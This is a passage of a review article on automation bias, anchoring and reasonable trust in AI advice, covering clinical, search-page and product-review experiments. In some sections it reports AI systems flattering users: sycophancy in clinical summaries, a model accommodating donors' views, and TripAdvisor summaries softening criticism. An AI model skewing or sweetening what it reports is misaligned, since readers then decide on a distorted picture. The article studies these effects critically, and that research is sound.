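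*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is one study that compares physicians with and without a language model. Some evidence also suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly increased accuracy, while wrong advice reduced it below the baseline.

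### Expertise, workload and ease of checking

Experience protected Dratsch's radiologists to some extent. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by about 37 percentage points in the very experienced group and about 60 in the inexperienced group. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, reports a much stronger effect of training level, with an odds ratio of 0.09 (1 would mean no effect). But the simulation included only 20 residents, and the researchers want larger studies to confirm the result.

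In the British mammography data, by contrast, CAD seems to have hurt the most skilled film readers. The two results are compatible. A missing mark can't cause a reader to miss a cancer they would have missed anyway, so on the hardest cancers the best readers had the most correct decisions to lose. Dratsch's three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so they had similar numbers of correct decisions to lose, and the difference in their losses is better evidence of how readily each group followed wrong advice.

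Familiarity with the technology may matter separately from medical skill. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, drawing on Goddard's review, describes the evidence on experience as conflicting. Clinicians who are more confident in their own decisions rely less on technology, but those who become used to it may doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information. Flawed advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had medical qualifications and AI training. Because all of them had the training, the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, whether nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented) reduce the bias.

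The evidence that workload makes automation bias worse is weaker in medicine than in aviation. Lyell and colleagues interrupted students with a dose calculation in some cases, and in others increased the number of drugs on the list from three to eight. Neither change affected the errors students made when alerts were wrong. But the experiment was a poor test of difficulty, because the longer cases were barely harder. Without alerts, students missed 48.3% of the unsafe drugs in long cases and 45.8% in short ones. The experiment does show that automation bias can occur when people have only one main task, which many researchers had doubted, so competition for attention can't be the whole explanation.

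*Cognitive reshaping* also reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check. But easy checking was not enough to prevent deference in Lyell's study. The students had the drug reference on screen, with instructions to trust it over the alerts, and they still withheld the safe drug in 64% of cases with wrong alerts.

Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed wrong advice even after opening all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Failing to look, which Skitka thought was the main cause of commission errors, is therefore not the only cause.

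How well doctors check an AI's advice may also depend on when they see it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. A doctor who has already reached a view can compare the advice with it. This may partly explain why the specialists in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* showed no detectable sign of copying the chatbot. They could question and examine the patient themselves, which nobody can do with a written case.

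### Premature closure

Premature closure is a related mistake that doctors make even without a computer. They stop at the first plausible diagnosis without properly considering the others. Suppose a man of 60 arrives with sudden chest pain, and the doctor immediately thinks of a heart attack. If the doctor looks no further, they may miss that his blood pressure is much lower in one arm than in the other. That difference can indicate a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, and some heart attack drugs are dangerous for a patient with a tear.

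A doctor makes a commission error by following wrong advice from software despite available information that contradicts it, such as treating a patient for a heart attack when the blood pressure readings don't fit that diagnosis. Premature closure means ending the search for alternative diagnoses too soon. It can occur without contradictory information, and even when the patient is having a heart attack as the software suggested.

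A commission error can also happen without premature closure. A doctor might consider both a heart attack and a torn aorta, examine the evidence for each, and then follow the software to the wrong one. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision for a diagnostic system's wrong advice in 6% of cases. Lyell and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Goddard's team, in which family doctors switched from a correct prescription to an incorrect one after seeing wrong advice. These clinicians had already reached the right answer, so a reminder to consider more possibilities might not have helped them.

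A suggested diagnosis could encourage premature closure by providing a plausible answer before the doctor has thought of any others. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* cites a study in which physicians were better at accepting correct suggestions than at rejecting wrong ones, and suggests that the proposed diagnosis may lead them to favour information that confirms it. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes warnings that convenient, fluent answers may lead trainees to accept a diagnosis too early and generate fewer hypotheses of their own. Many of these warnings come from opinion papers and surveys, which can't show that the models have this effect.

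The trial in Pakistan is not a good test of it either. To earn full marks, every physician had to give three possible diagnoses, with findings for and against each, even if they would normally have stopped at ChatGPT's first suggestion. An experiment on premature closure would let physicians stop when they liked and compare how many diagnoses they had seriously considered by then, with and without AI advice. If the advice reduced that number, it would have narrowed what they considered, even among physicians whose final diagnosis was correct.

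## Anchoring, and how to tell it from reasonable trust

A physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis from a program that is right nine times in ten may still have reasoned well. The experiments on prescriptions, mammograms and diagnoses measure how often people follow bad advice, but judging whether people trusted the advice too much also requires knowing how much trust it deserved. Similarly, when a committee member reads a favourable summary of supplier B and then rates B highly, only the unjustified part of the summary's effect on the rating is anchoring.

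### A number from a wheel

One way to isolate anchoring is to show people a number that carries no information. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman did this in an experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They then asked participants whether the percentage of African countries that belonged to the United Nations was above or below that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65.

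The anchoring index expresses the size of this effect as a single number:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 would mean the wheel had no effect, and an index of 1 would mean the estimates moved as far as the wheel's numbers did. The participants had good reason to think the wheel was random, so the justified index was 0 and all 0.36 counts as anchoring.

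The index compares two groups that both saw an anchor, so it can't show what people would have guessed without one. To find out, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first asked a separate "calibration group" for estimates without an anchor. They set their low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. They could then say, for example, that an anchor had moved the typical person from the middle of the calibration group to its 70th percentile, and combine results from questions about different quantities. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) puts the usual index for people at about 0.49.

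The effect is easy to reproduce. The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* ranks it among the most robust findings in psychology and says 20 participants are enough for a classroom demonstration. It is much less clear how far the result applies to a number that someone had a good reason to provide.

Jason Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, gives an example that lies between the two. People asked whether Elvis Presley was older or younger than 45 when he died will guess a lower age than people asked about 75. But they may reasonably assume that the questioner chose the number for a reason, which would make it informative. A figure in a summary is more like the 45 in this question than the 10 on the wheel, since it normally comes from the source material.

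Starting from a relevant figure is often sensible. In Collins's example, a buyer prices a four-bedroom house by starting from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. The abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes such shortcuts as "highly economical and usually effective", although they lead to predictable errors.

### How much weight a summary deserves

Suppose a committee member has worked out that supplier B will cost 10 million over the whole contract, and then reads a summary that puts the cost at 14 million. The share of the gap that the member crosses is the weight they give to the summary:

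weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (summary's figure − first estimate)

If the two figures are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the best estimate is their average, 12 million, which gives the summary a weight of 0.5. A member who settles on 13 million has given it a weight of 0.75. They moved three million from their own figure, but the information they had justified moving only two million.

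The two figures will rarely be equally reliable. When they aren't, each deserves a weight that depends on the square of its typical error:

deserved weight of the summary = (reader's error)² / ((reader's error)² + (summary's error)²)

If the member's estimates are typically out by 2 million and the summary's by 1 million, the summary should get a weight of 4/5. The justified answer is then 13.2 million, so the member who said 13 million moved slightly too little. If these errors are reversed, the summary should get a weight of only 1/5, which makes the justified answer 10.8 million and 13 million much too high. An experimenter who knows only that the member moved from 10 million to 13 million can't tell whether anchoring occurred.

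The calculation changes again if the two sources overlap. The member may have taken their own figure from the same file that the model summarised, so the two figures may share some errors. In the case where the summary is the better source, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors raises the summary's deserved weight from 0.8 to 1. The member's own figure then adds no useful information, so they should adopt the summary's 14 million.

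People often give advice less weight than this reasoning recommends. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, although 50% would generally be rational for well-meant, independent advice. It also cites a study in which family doctors estimating cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's advice on average. These averages don't show how individuals responded. An average of 30% could come from 100 people who each moved 30% of the way, or from 30 who adopted the advice completely and 70 who ignored it.

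Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment shows how hard it is to infer anchoring from the weight given to an AI's estimate. They asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the same people judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI gave only a number, with no text summary. In a statistical model of the second set of estimates, the person's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44.

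The researchers treat the positive weight on the AI, 0.44, as evidence of anchoring. But this is below the 50% they cite as rational, and using the AI made people more accurate. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with ten seconds per image. A weight of 0.44 would be excessive only if the AI were clearly less reliable than the pathologists.

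The weight may also overstate the AI's influence, because no group judged the images a second time without the AI. The AI's estimate and a pathologist's second estimate both depend on the cells in the image, so they would agree to some extent even if the pathologist never saw the AI's estimate. The statistical model would count this agreement as influence. The lack of a comparison group also affects the 38 cases out of 560 in which someone changed a correct classification to an incorrect one in line with the AI, since some of those people might have changed their minds anyway.

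Under the ten-second limit, the weight pathologists gave the AI's predictions rose from 0.41 to 0.48, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as stronger anchoring. Reasonable trust could produce the same increase, because hurried pathologists made larger errors on their own while the AI's predictions did not get worse. If 0.41 was the right weight without a time limit, the formula for the deserved weight gives about 0.47 with one. The calculation is rough because it assumes independent errors, but it accounts for nearly all of the increase.

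### Learning, persuasion and deference

Anchoring is only one reason a reader's view may move towards a summary. Suppose a committee member learns from the summary that B delivers 98% of its orders on time, and now thinks better of B. Finding the figure in the file would have changed their mind just as much.

A summary can persuade the member without telling them anything new. They may already know B's prices and delivery record, but the summary convinces them that late deliveries would cost more than B's higher prices. If the member defers to the summary instead, they accept that B is a strong candidate without weighing the reasons, because earlier summaries from the same program turned out to be right.

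To test for anchoring, someone could then tell the member that the 14 million was a typing error and referred to a different contract. A member who had learned from the figure, or deferred to it, should go back to 10 million. If the member says 11 million instead, the figure is still affecting their judgement even though it no longer gives them any relevant information.

Learning, persuasion and deference can all lead a reader to a wrong judgement if the fact is false, the argument misleading or the program unreliable, but anchoring would need a different remedy. A member who defers too much may only need to be told how often the summaries are wrong, whereas an anchored member may know the error rate and still stay too close to the figure.

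Asking people how much they trust a machine doesn't reveal how much it influences their decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants talked to a language model or another person about how much money to donate. They rated the model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups that received AI advice, human advice and no advice.

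One explanation is that the model's suggestions were close to what people would have given anyway. When advisers suggested an amount, the models' average was £36.70 and the human advisers' was £35.90, and the model tended to accommodate the user's own view. A person can trust an adviser completely and still not change their answer if the adviser recommends what they already had in mind. The formula for weight divides by the gap between the advice and the first estimate, so the result is meaningless when that gap is close to zero.

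### The same summary in two places on a page

In April 2025, Xu and colleagues showed 2,004 American adults mock search pages about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed 12 results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. About 400 participants saw only the results. The others also saw an AI summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page.

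The researchers had instructed the model, GPT-4o, to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. It worked from the headlines and snippets on the page, so every fact in the summaries was also available to the control group. Afterwards, participants used six-point scales to rate their attitude to the subject, how likely they were to use or consume it, and their support for a related policy.

The table gives the results as effect sizes (d). Positive numbers are shifts towards the benefit side and negative numbers towards the harm side. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

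| Outcome | Benefit summary against none | Harm summary against none | Benefit summary, top against middle | Harm summary, top against middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25* | −0.27* | 0.10 | −0.17* |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 | −0.21* | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Policy support | 0.04 | −0.23* | −0.02 | −0.07 |

Summaries of harms and summaries of benefits both changed attitudes. Xu and colleagues also report that providing a summary affected intentions and policy support, but this effect came mainly from the harm summaries. The benefit summaries had no reliable effect on either when analysed separately.

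Some of the shift may have been justified, even though the summaries added no facts. The whole shift would be unjustified if participants in the control group had carefully read all 12 results, but the median participant finished the entire study in under five minutes, so many probably skimmed. A summary could have taught them facts they would otherwise have missed. Participants with and without a summary spent similar amounts of time on the page, so longer reading doesn't explain the shift, but they may have taken in different things in that time.

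Participants may also have drawn a reasonable but false inference from the summary. Someone who reads an "AI Overview" that mentions only benefits may conclude that the results on the page mostly favour raw milk. That would be a fair conclusion if the summary were meant to represent all the results, but the researchers had instructed the model not to do that. The effect of about 0.25 therefore combines learning, persuasion, deference and possibly anchoring, in unknown proportions.

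Comparing summaries at the top of the page with summaries in the middle is a cleaner test, because any difference comes only from the order. Moving a harm summary from the middle to the top shifted attitudes by a further 0.17. The effect for benefit summaries was smaller and could be due to chance, and position made no reliable difference to intentions or policy support.

Position therefore seems to matter less than having a summary at all. The figures imply that a benefit summary improved attitudes by about 0.30 points on the six-point scale when it was in the middle of the page, compared with 0.45 at the top. For harm summaries, the shifts were about 0.27 in the middle and 0.53 at the top. Between half and two-thirds of the effect therefore remained when the summary was in the middle.

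Even the difference between top and middle may not be due to anchoring. A summary in the middle of a page is easier to miss, so fewer participants may have read it. People also know that search engines rank results by estimated relevance, so they may give some weight to a position at the top. To rule out both explanations, an experimenter would have to make sure that every participant read the summary and tell them that its position was chosen at random.

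The results show some evidence of deference. Participants with more trust in AI moved further towards the summary on several of the measures. Pure anchoring doesn't obviously explain this, since a number from a wheel should influence people equally whether or not they trust computers. Participants who knew little about the subject also moved further after reading about its benefits, which makes sense because people should revise a less reliable first opinion more readily. But the researchers asked about trust and familiarity after participants had seen the page, so the summary could have influenced those answers too.

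All of these measurements came immediately after people looked at a static page. The participants had no decision to make and couldn't open a result to check it.

### An AI that people believed was 85% accurate

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, studied anchoring on recommendations. They began with a precise definition. In their model, a person who must choose between two answers combines the evidence in the case, the AI's recommendation and any prior expectation:

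odds = (evidence in the case)^α × (AI's recommendation)^β × (prior expectation)^γ

A person who gives everything its proper weight has exponents of 1. Anchoring means β is greater than 1, so the recommendation counts for more than its reliability justifies.

Suppose an AI that is right 85% of the time predicts that a student will pass a course. Its prediction favours a pass by 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. If you think the student's record favours a fail by 3 to 1, the combined odds are 5.7/3, or 1.9 to 1, in favour of a pass, and you should follow the AI. If you think the record favours a fail by 10 to 1, you should override it. An anchored person with a β of 2 would treat the prediction as odds of about 32 to 1 and follow the AI in both cases.

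When the record favours a fail by 3 to 1, the reasonable person and the anchored person give the same answer. Their answers differ only with the stronger evidence. To detect anchoring, an experimenter therefore needs to know how strong each participant's own evidence was and how accurate they believed the AI to be.

Rastogi and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI. In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail, after practising on 15 students and seeing the correct answers. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure. In the 36 test cases, the AI was right only 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its correct predictions.

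The workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. They rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25, which the researchers interpret as evidence that time reduces anchoring. However, the estimated trend was only just distinguishable from zero. It also has a simpler explanation. Workers who had only 10 seconds with a student's record had less evidence to weigh against the prediction, so they had more reason to accept it.

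The second experiment, with 479 workers, included a group that worked without the AI. The researchers again advertised the AI as 85% accurate, but it was right in about 60% of cases. Workers could see three facts about each student that the AI lacked, including how many hours the student studied. The effect was clearest when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. Workers without the AI were right in 61.8% of these cases, while the four groups with the AI averaged between 36.2% and 43.8%. One of these four groups had the same 25 seconds as the workers without the AI and was right in only 37.5%, so a difference in time can't explain the gap.

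The AI's mistakes caused people to make mistakes. Collins objects to calling this anchoring bias. He argues that using information isn't a bias merely because the information makes the decision worse. The workers had heard that the AI was 85% accurate, and their practice confirmed it. To avoid losing any accuracy when the AI was wrong, they would have had to ignore it completely, which would have been foolish if the AI really was that accurate.

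Without the AI, the workers were right 61.9% of the time, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. Someone that accurate should usually defer to an adviser whose recommendations are worth 5.7 to 1. The workers' trust would have been excessive if they had known that the AI was right only 60% of the time, since its recommendations would then have been worth 1.5 to 1.

Collins also points out that the AI helped people when it was right. Overall, the groups with the AI were right 61% to 61.9% of the time, almost exactly the same as the group without it. The gains and losses cancelled out because the AI was about as accurate as the workers. He suspects that if it had really been 85% accurate, the workers would have lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice.

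One group learned whether the AI's confidence in each prediction was high or low. In the cases where the AI was unsure and wrong, these workers had the highest accuracy of the groups that saw the predictions, 43.8%. They seem to have followed the AI less when they knew it was less reliable, as someone using it for information would. But they still did much worse than people who never saw the predictions, so the result doesn't rule out anchoring.

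Collins's argument doesn't prove that the workers' trust was reasonable, either. Some of the predictions in the test must have looked wrong to people who had just practised the task, and a careful worker would have started to doubt the 85%. Nobody asked the workers how accurate they thought the AI was by the end, so the experiment can't establish whether they gave its recommendations too much weight or too little.

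He goes further and argues that people usually follow algorithms too little. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together tended to perform worse than the better of the two alone. This result fits his view, but it would also appear if people followed the AI when it was wrong and overrode it when it was right. In an experiment he also cites, people who could alter ten of a statistical model's forecasts made them less accurate on average. Statistical models are well suited to such forecasts, so the result may not apply to a summary that leaves out a supplier.

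### Experiments that could separate anchoring from trust

The most direct way to tell anchoring from reasonable trust is to show people the same number with different explanations of where it came from. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) applies this design to language models, attributing identical numbers to either a random generator or a reliable source. Any shift toward the "random" number is anchoring, because a random number deserves no weight. The results don't show how strongly people anchor, but the design would work just as well with human readers.

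With the suppliers, the experiment might run as follows. Every participant reads the same file and the same summary, except that the summary puts B's cost at 14 million for half of them and 8 million for the other half. Some participants learn that the figure comes from an estimator about as accurate as they are. Others learn that it is a placeholder that a computer picked at random. Suppose the results are these (the medians are invented):

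| Stated origin of the figure | Median after 14 million | Median after 8 million | Index | Justified index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate estimator | 12.5 million | 9.2 million | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Random placeholder | 11.2 million | 10.0 million | 0.20 | 0 |

These readers would be anchored, since a random figure moved them by a fifth of the difference. But they gave an informative figure only slightly more weight than it deserved. A researcher who tested only random figures might greatly overestimate the harm that ordinary summaries do, while one who tested only informative figures and had no benchmark might mistake the whole 0.55 for bias.

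The hard part of telling anchoring from reasonable trust is establishing how much the advice should have changed someone's confidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) calculates how much an ideal reasoner would change its confidence after receiving advice of known accuracy, and compares this with the actual change. The language models in that experiment changed their confidence 2.58 times as much as an ideal reasoner would when the advice contradicted them, but only 1.1 times as much when it agreed. This method would answer Collins's objection if it were applied to people, provided that the stated accuracy was true and participants believed it.

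It would also help to vary how much people already know. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* reports that a language model ignored anchors on general-knowledge questions it could answer, with an anchoring index of zero. On questions about invented quantities, it more or less repeated the anchor, with an index of 0.90 to 1.01. The paper notes that this may have been rational despite looking like extreme anchoring, because the anchor was the only information the model had. It proposes using questions on which knowledge varies by degrees. Similarly, if committees had read none, half or all of B's ten pages, those that had read more should give the summary less weight. If the summary influenced them all equally, that would be hard to explain as reasonable trust.

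All three designs depend on knowing how far a judgement ought to move. This is easiest to calculate when the judgement is a number or a probability, but much of what a summary conveys is neither. If a page of praise raises a member's rating of B from 6 to 8 out of 10, there is no agreed formula for how much of that increase the praise justified. Researchers can instead compare versions of a summary that present the same facts in a different order or tone. If the rating depends on the version, the facts can't fully justify it.

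## What summaries leave out and how they change the tone

A reader can give a summary the weight it deserves and still reach the wrong view, because the model may have changed the information before the reader saw it. Suppose the file shows that supplier B delivered 98% of its orders on time last year and 80% the year before, but the summary gives only the 98%. A committee member who knows that the model rarely misreports a figure has good reason to believe it, and will overrate B, though not because of anchoring. The formula for the weight a summary deserves doesn't help here, because it assumes that the summary's errors are as likely to be too high as too low, while a summary that leaves out bad years always errs in the supplier's favour.

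The missing 80% is information the summary leaves out. A summary can also mislead by changing the framing, for example by using a warmer tone than the file does. A model may give too much weight to the opening of its source, so the summary reflects the first pages more than the later ones, even when the later pages matter more.

### Measuring tone and position

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) at the University of California San Diego devised ways to measure how much summaries shift a text's framing and over-weight its opening. They described these measures in a preprint, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, and published the final results five months later in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. They had language models summarise Amazon reviews of electronic goods and interviews from the American broadcasters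 NPR and CNN.

To measure changes of tone, they used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each source text and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. They then counted the summaries whose label had changed:

framing score = summaries with a different label from their source / all summaries

To measure position, they cut each source text into three equal parts. A program converted each part, and the summary, into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, and they calculated how similar the summary was to each part. Two texts with identical representations would have a similarity of 1. The opening score is the share of summaries for which:

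similarity to the first third > similarity to the middle third + 0.05

In the final version, summaries changed the tone in 26.42% of cases and favoured the opening of the text in 10.12%, averaged across all models and both kinds of text. The preprint's figures were lower, at 21.86% and 5.94%. The difference comes from two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, that the team added during peer review. Alessa and colleagues gave these models' scores in a reply to a reviewer, and averaging them with the scores in the preprint produces the published figures exactly.

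| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Opening favoured, reviews | Opening favoured, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

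The two newer models changed the tone more often than most of the older ones and favoured the opening of the review about three times as often, but they may have summarised different reviews. The preprint describes a random sample of 1,000 reviews, while the reply to peer reviewers describes the 1,000 longest, which averaged about 2,180 tokens, or perhaps 1,600 words. Few shoppers write reviews that long, and a longer text gives a model more to leave out. All six models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how often current models change the tone or favour the opening.

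### How much of the change is distortion

In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of texts at random, it would give different labels to about 15% of reviews and summaries that had the same tone, which is as high as the score for Llama-3-8B on reviews. The true error rate is probably lower, because when GPT-4o-mini mislabels a review, it is likely to mislabel the summary in the same way. Some of the 8% may also come from customers whose stars don't match their words. Still, the lowest scores in the table could be largely noise.

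The label can also change when the summary is sensible. In one of the preprint's examples, a customer liked a Samsung tablet's apps, speed and light weight, disliked its storage, battery and speakers, and said at the end that they were returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept the apps, most of the complaints and the return, but left out the speed and weight. The label changed from neutral to negative, which counts as a framing shift, although a shopper might think the summary captured the customer's verdict well.

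The opening score depends heavily on the margin of 0.05, which Alessa and colleagues call a simple heuristic. On average, summaries were closer to the first third than to the middle by only 0.001 to 0.028, depending on the model and the kind of text. These differences are statistically significant, but even a tiny difference can be with about 1,000 texts of each kind. The opening may also deserve more space in a summary, because a review often names the product and gives a verdict in its first lines.

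The team argued that every part of an interview is equally valid, so a summary should not favour any part over another. The paper's senior reviewer replied that, if this were true, there would be no point in summarising. Another reviewer objected that the paper had no human summaries for comparison, and the team agreed that the paper can't show whether models change a text more than people do. The team thinks it is more useful to ask whether the changes are acceptable, because companies use models to write far more summaries than people ever could.

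### What "32% more likely" means

The same reviewer complained that the team had not shown any effect on people's decisions, so the team added an experiment with 70 participants. Some read original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, and others read summaries written by a language model. They then said whether they would buy the products. The team had deliberately chosen cases in which the model turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary.

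According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, participants said they would buy in 83.7% of cases after reading a summary and in 52.3% after reading an original review. The paper's abstract describes this as "32% more likely", but 32 is the difference in percentage points between the rounded figures, 84 and 52. The relative increase was about 60%. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product.

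Both the abstract and UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* present the finding as an effect of reading AI summaries. But the experiment tested only summaries that had made the review more favourable, and according to the university's account, the team chose extreme examples. No group read a faithful summary of the same review, so the experiment can't show how much of the 31 points came from the change of tone. A summary is also shorter and usually better written than a customer's review, and either quality might make a product more appealing.

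The strength of the statistical evidence is also hard to judge. The reported test result (χ² = 78) implies roughly 700 choices if the two conditions were of equal size, or about ten per participant. A chi-squared test treats these choices as independent, but answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. The difference is large enough that it would probably still be significant in a stricter test that accounted for this.

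The experiment shows how much a changed summary can affect a reader who believes it, but it doesn't show anchoring. Someone who reads that a headset is comfortable and sounds good should want it more than someone who reads that it broke within a week.

### Whether summaries add praise

For all four models the preprint covers, the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral, and Alessa and colleagues conclude that the models tend to play down praise. This fits poorly with UC San Diego's explanation of the result, which is that language models introduce a positive framing. The table below adds up the preprint's figures by direction of change, as shares of all the review summaries each model wrote.

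| Model | Became positive | Became more favourable (including the first column) | Became less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.0% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.9% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

For three of the four models, changes in the two directions were nearly equally common. Participants in the purchase experiment saw only the kind of change in the first column, which affected about 4% of summaries. If every such change raised the purchase rate by 31 percentage points and all other summaries had no effect, summaries would raise the overall rate by a little over one point. Depending on the model, 66% to 81% of the changes produced neutral summaries, so the changes mainly made the tone of reviews more neutral rather than more positive.

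But these shares depend on how many of the original reviews were positive. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 reviews were positive and 150 were negative (these numbers are invented). GPT-3.5-turbo made 76 positive reviews less favourable and 53 negative reviews more favourable, which would be 11% of the positive reviews and 35% of the negative ones. Negative reviews would then be about three times as likely as positive ones to change in tone, even though the most common change was from positive to neutral. Such summaries would be more likely to mislead a shopper trying to avoid a bad product than the totals suggest.

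AI summaries on a working website also appear to soften criticism. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared the AI summaries that TripAdvisor displayed for 905 American hotels in November 2025 with 96,630 guest reviews. On a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), scored by a program called VADER, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was widest for hotels rated around 2.5 to 3 stars and for those with few reviews, and it narrowed towards zero for five-star hotels. The summaries therefore made good and bad hotels look more alike, and travellers couldn't correct for this by marking every hotel down by the same amount.

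Discussing the study in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, Holtz (2026) calls its claim about AI summaries too broad for one website and one summariser, and asks whether the result would hold with another measure of sentiment. The result may depend on the measure, because VADER adds up the favourable and unfavourable words in a text and compresses the total into a fixed scale, so a long text with mostly favourable words scores close to 1. Suppose that 85% of a hotel's guests write reviews that score 0.95 and the rest write reviews that score −0.6. The average is about 0.72. A single summary that gave 85% of its space to praise and 15% to complaints might score well above 0.9, even though it represented the guests fairly. The gap between the summary's score and the average review score would also be wider for hotels that divide their guests, and almost zero for hotels that everybody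 likes.

In a Princeton thesis, *AI Summarization and Customer Decision-Making in E-Commerce*, Zhang (2026) tested summaries of customer reviews in a controlled experiment with simulated purchases. People with a positive attitude to AI chose to buy significantly less often when they saw the summaries. If summaries generally made products look better, they should have bought more. The summaries also made participants' estimates of product prices slightly more accurate. This difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

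The San Diego researchers chose summaries that reversed a review's tone. Zhang's results are consistent with theirs, but suggest that the effect of those summaries is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary ones. Zhang's participants also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster with summaries, and those with a negative attitude to AI took longer. By contrast, Li, Nie and colleagues found in *The Impact of AI-Generated Product Summaries on the Speed and Efficiency* that summaries made shoppers on two Chinese deal sites decide faster. Those shoppers were making real choices, but the researchers inferred the effect from changes in behaviour on the sites instead of assigning people at random.

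### Clinical notes and research findings

A small difference in wording can matter more in a hospital than on a shopping site. In January 2024, Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan published a short opinion article on AI-generated clinical summaries in the medical journal *JAMA*. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) reports their concern that such summaries lack Food and Drug Administration oversight. They also warned that a model may summarise the same patient in different ways, which "might impact clinician decisions", in the words of This Week Health's *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy* (2024).

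Suppose a patient who is short of breath has both heart failure and a recent chest infection in their notes. One accurate summary might open with the heart failure and another with the infection, and a hurried doctor might start by treating whichever they read about first. Both summaries would pass an ordinary accuracy check. EHRIntelligence reports that Goodman wants standards to go beyond accuracy, with tests for small but clinically important errors and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to produce what its user seems to want. The article is a warning and doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

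Human summaries have faults too. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had family doctors invent 70 realistic patient records, each covering ten consultations. GPT-4 and a doctor each summarised every record in about 100 words, and three other doctors rated both versions. The raters scored the doctors' summaries slightly higher overall (7.39 out of 10, against 7.00 for GPT-4's). But they thought GPT-4 was less likely to leave out important information, and found a similar number of inaccuracies in both sets.

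GPT-4 seems to have left out less partly because it was less selective. Raters agreed that a summary contained nothing superfluous in 92% of their ratings of doctors' summaries and 41% of their ratings of GPT-4's. They also correctly guessed who had written a summary about 90% of the time, so the ratings weren't truly blind. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), which covers 100 real hospital stays in San Francisco, reached a different result on completeness. The model's summaries were less comprehensive than the physicians' and more likely to contain errors, although reviewers rated their overall quality about the same.

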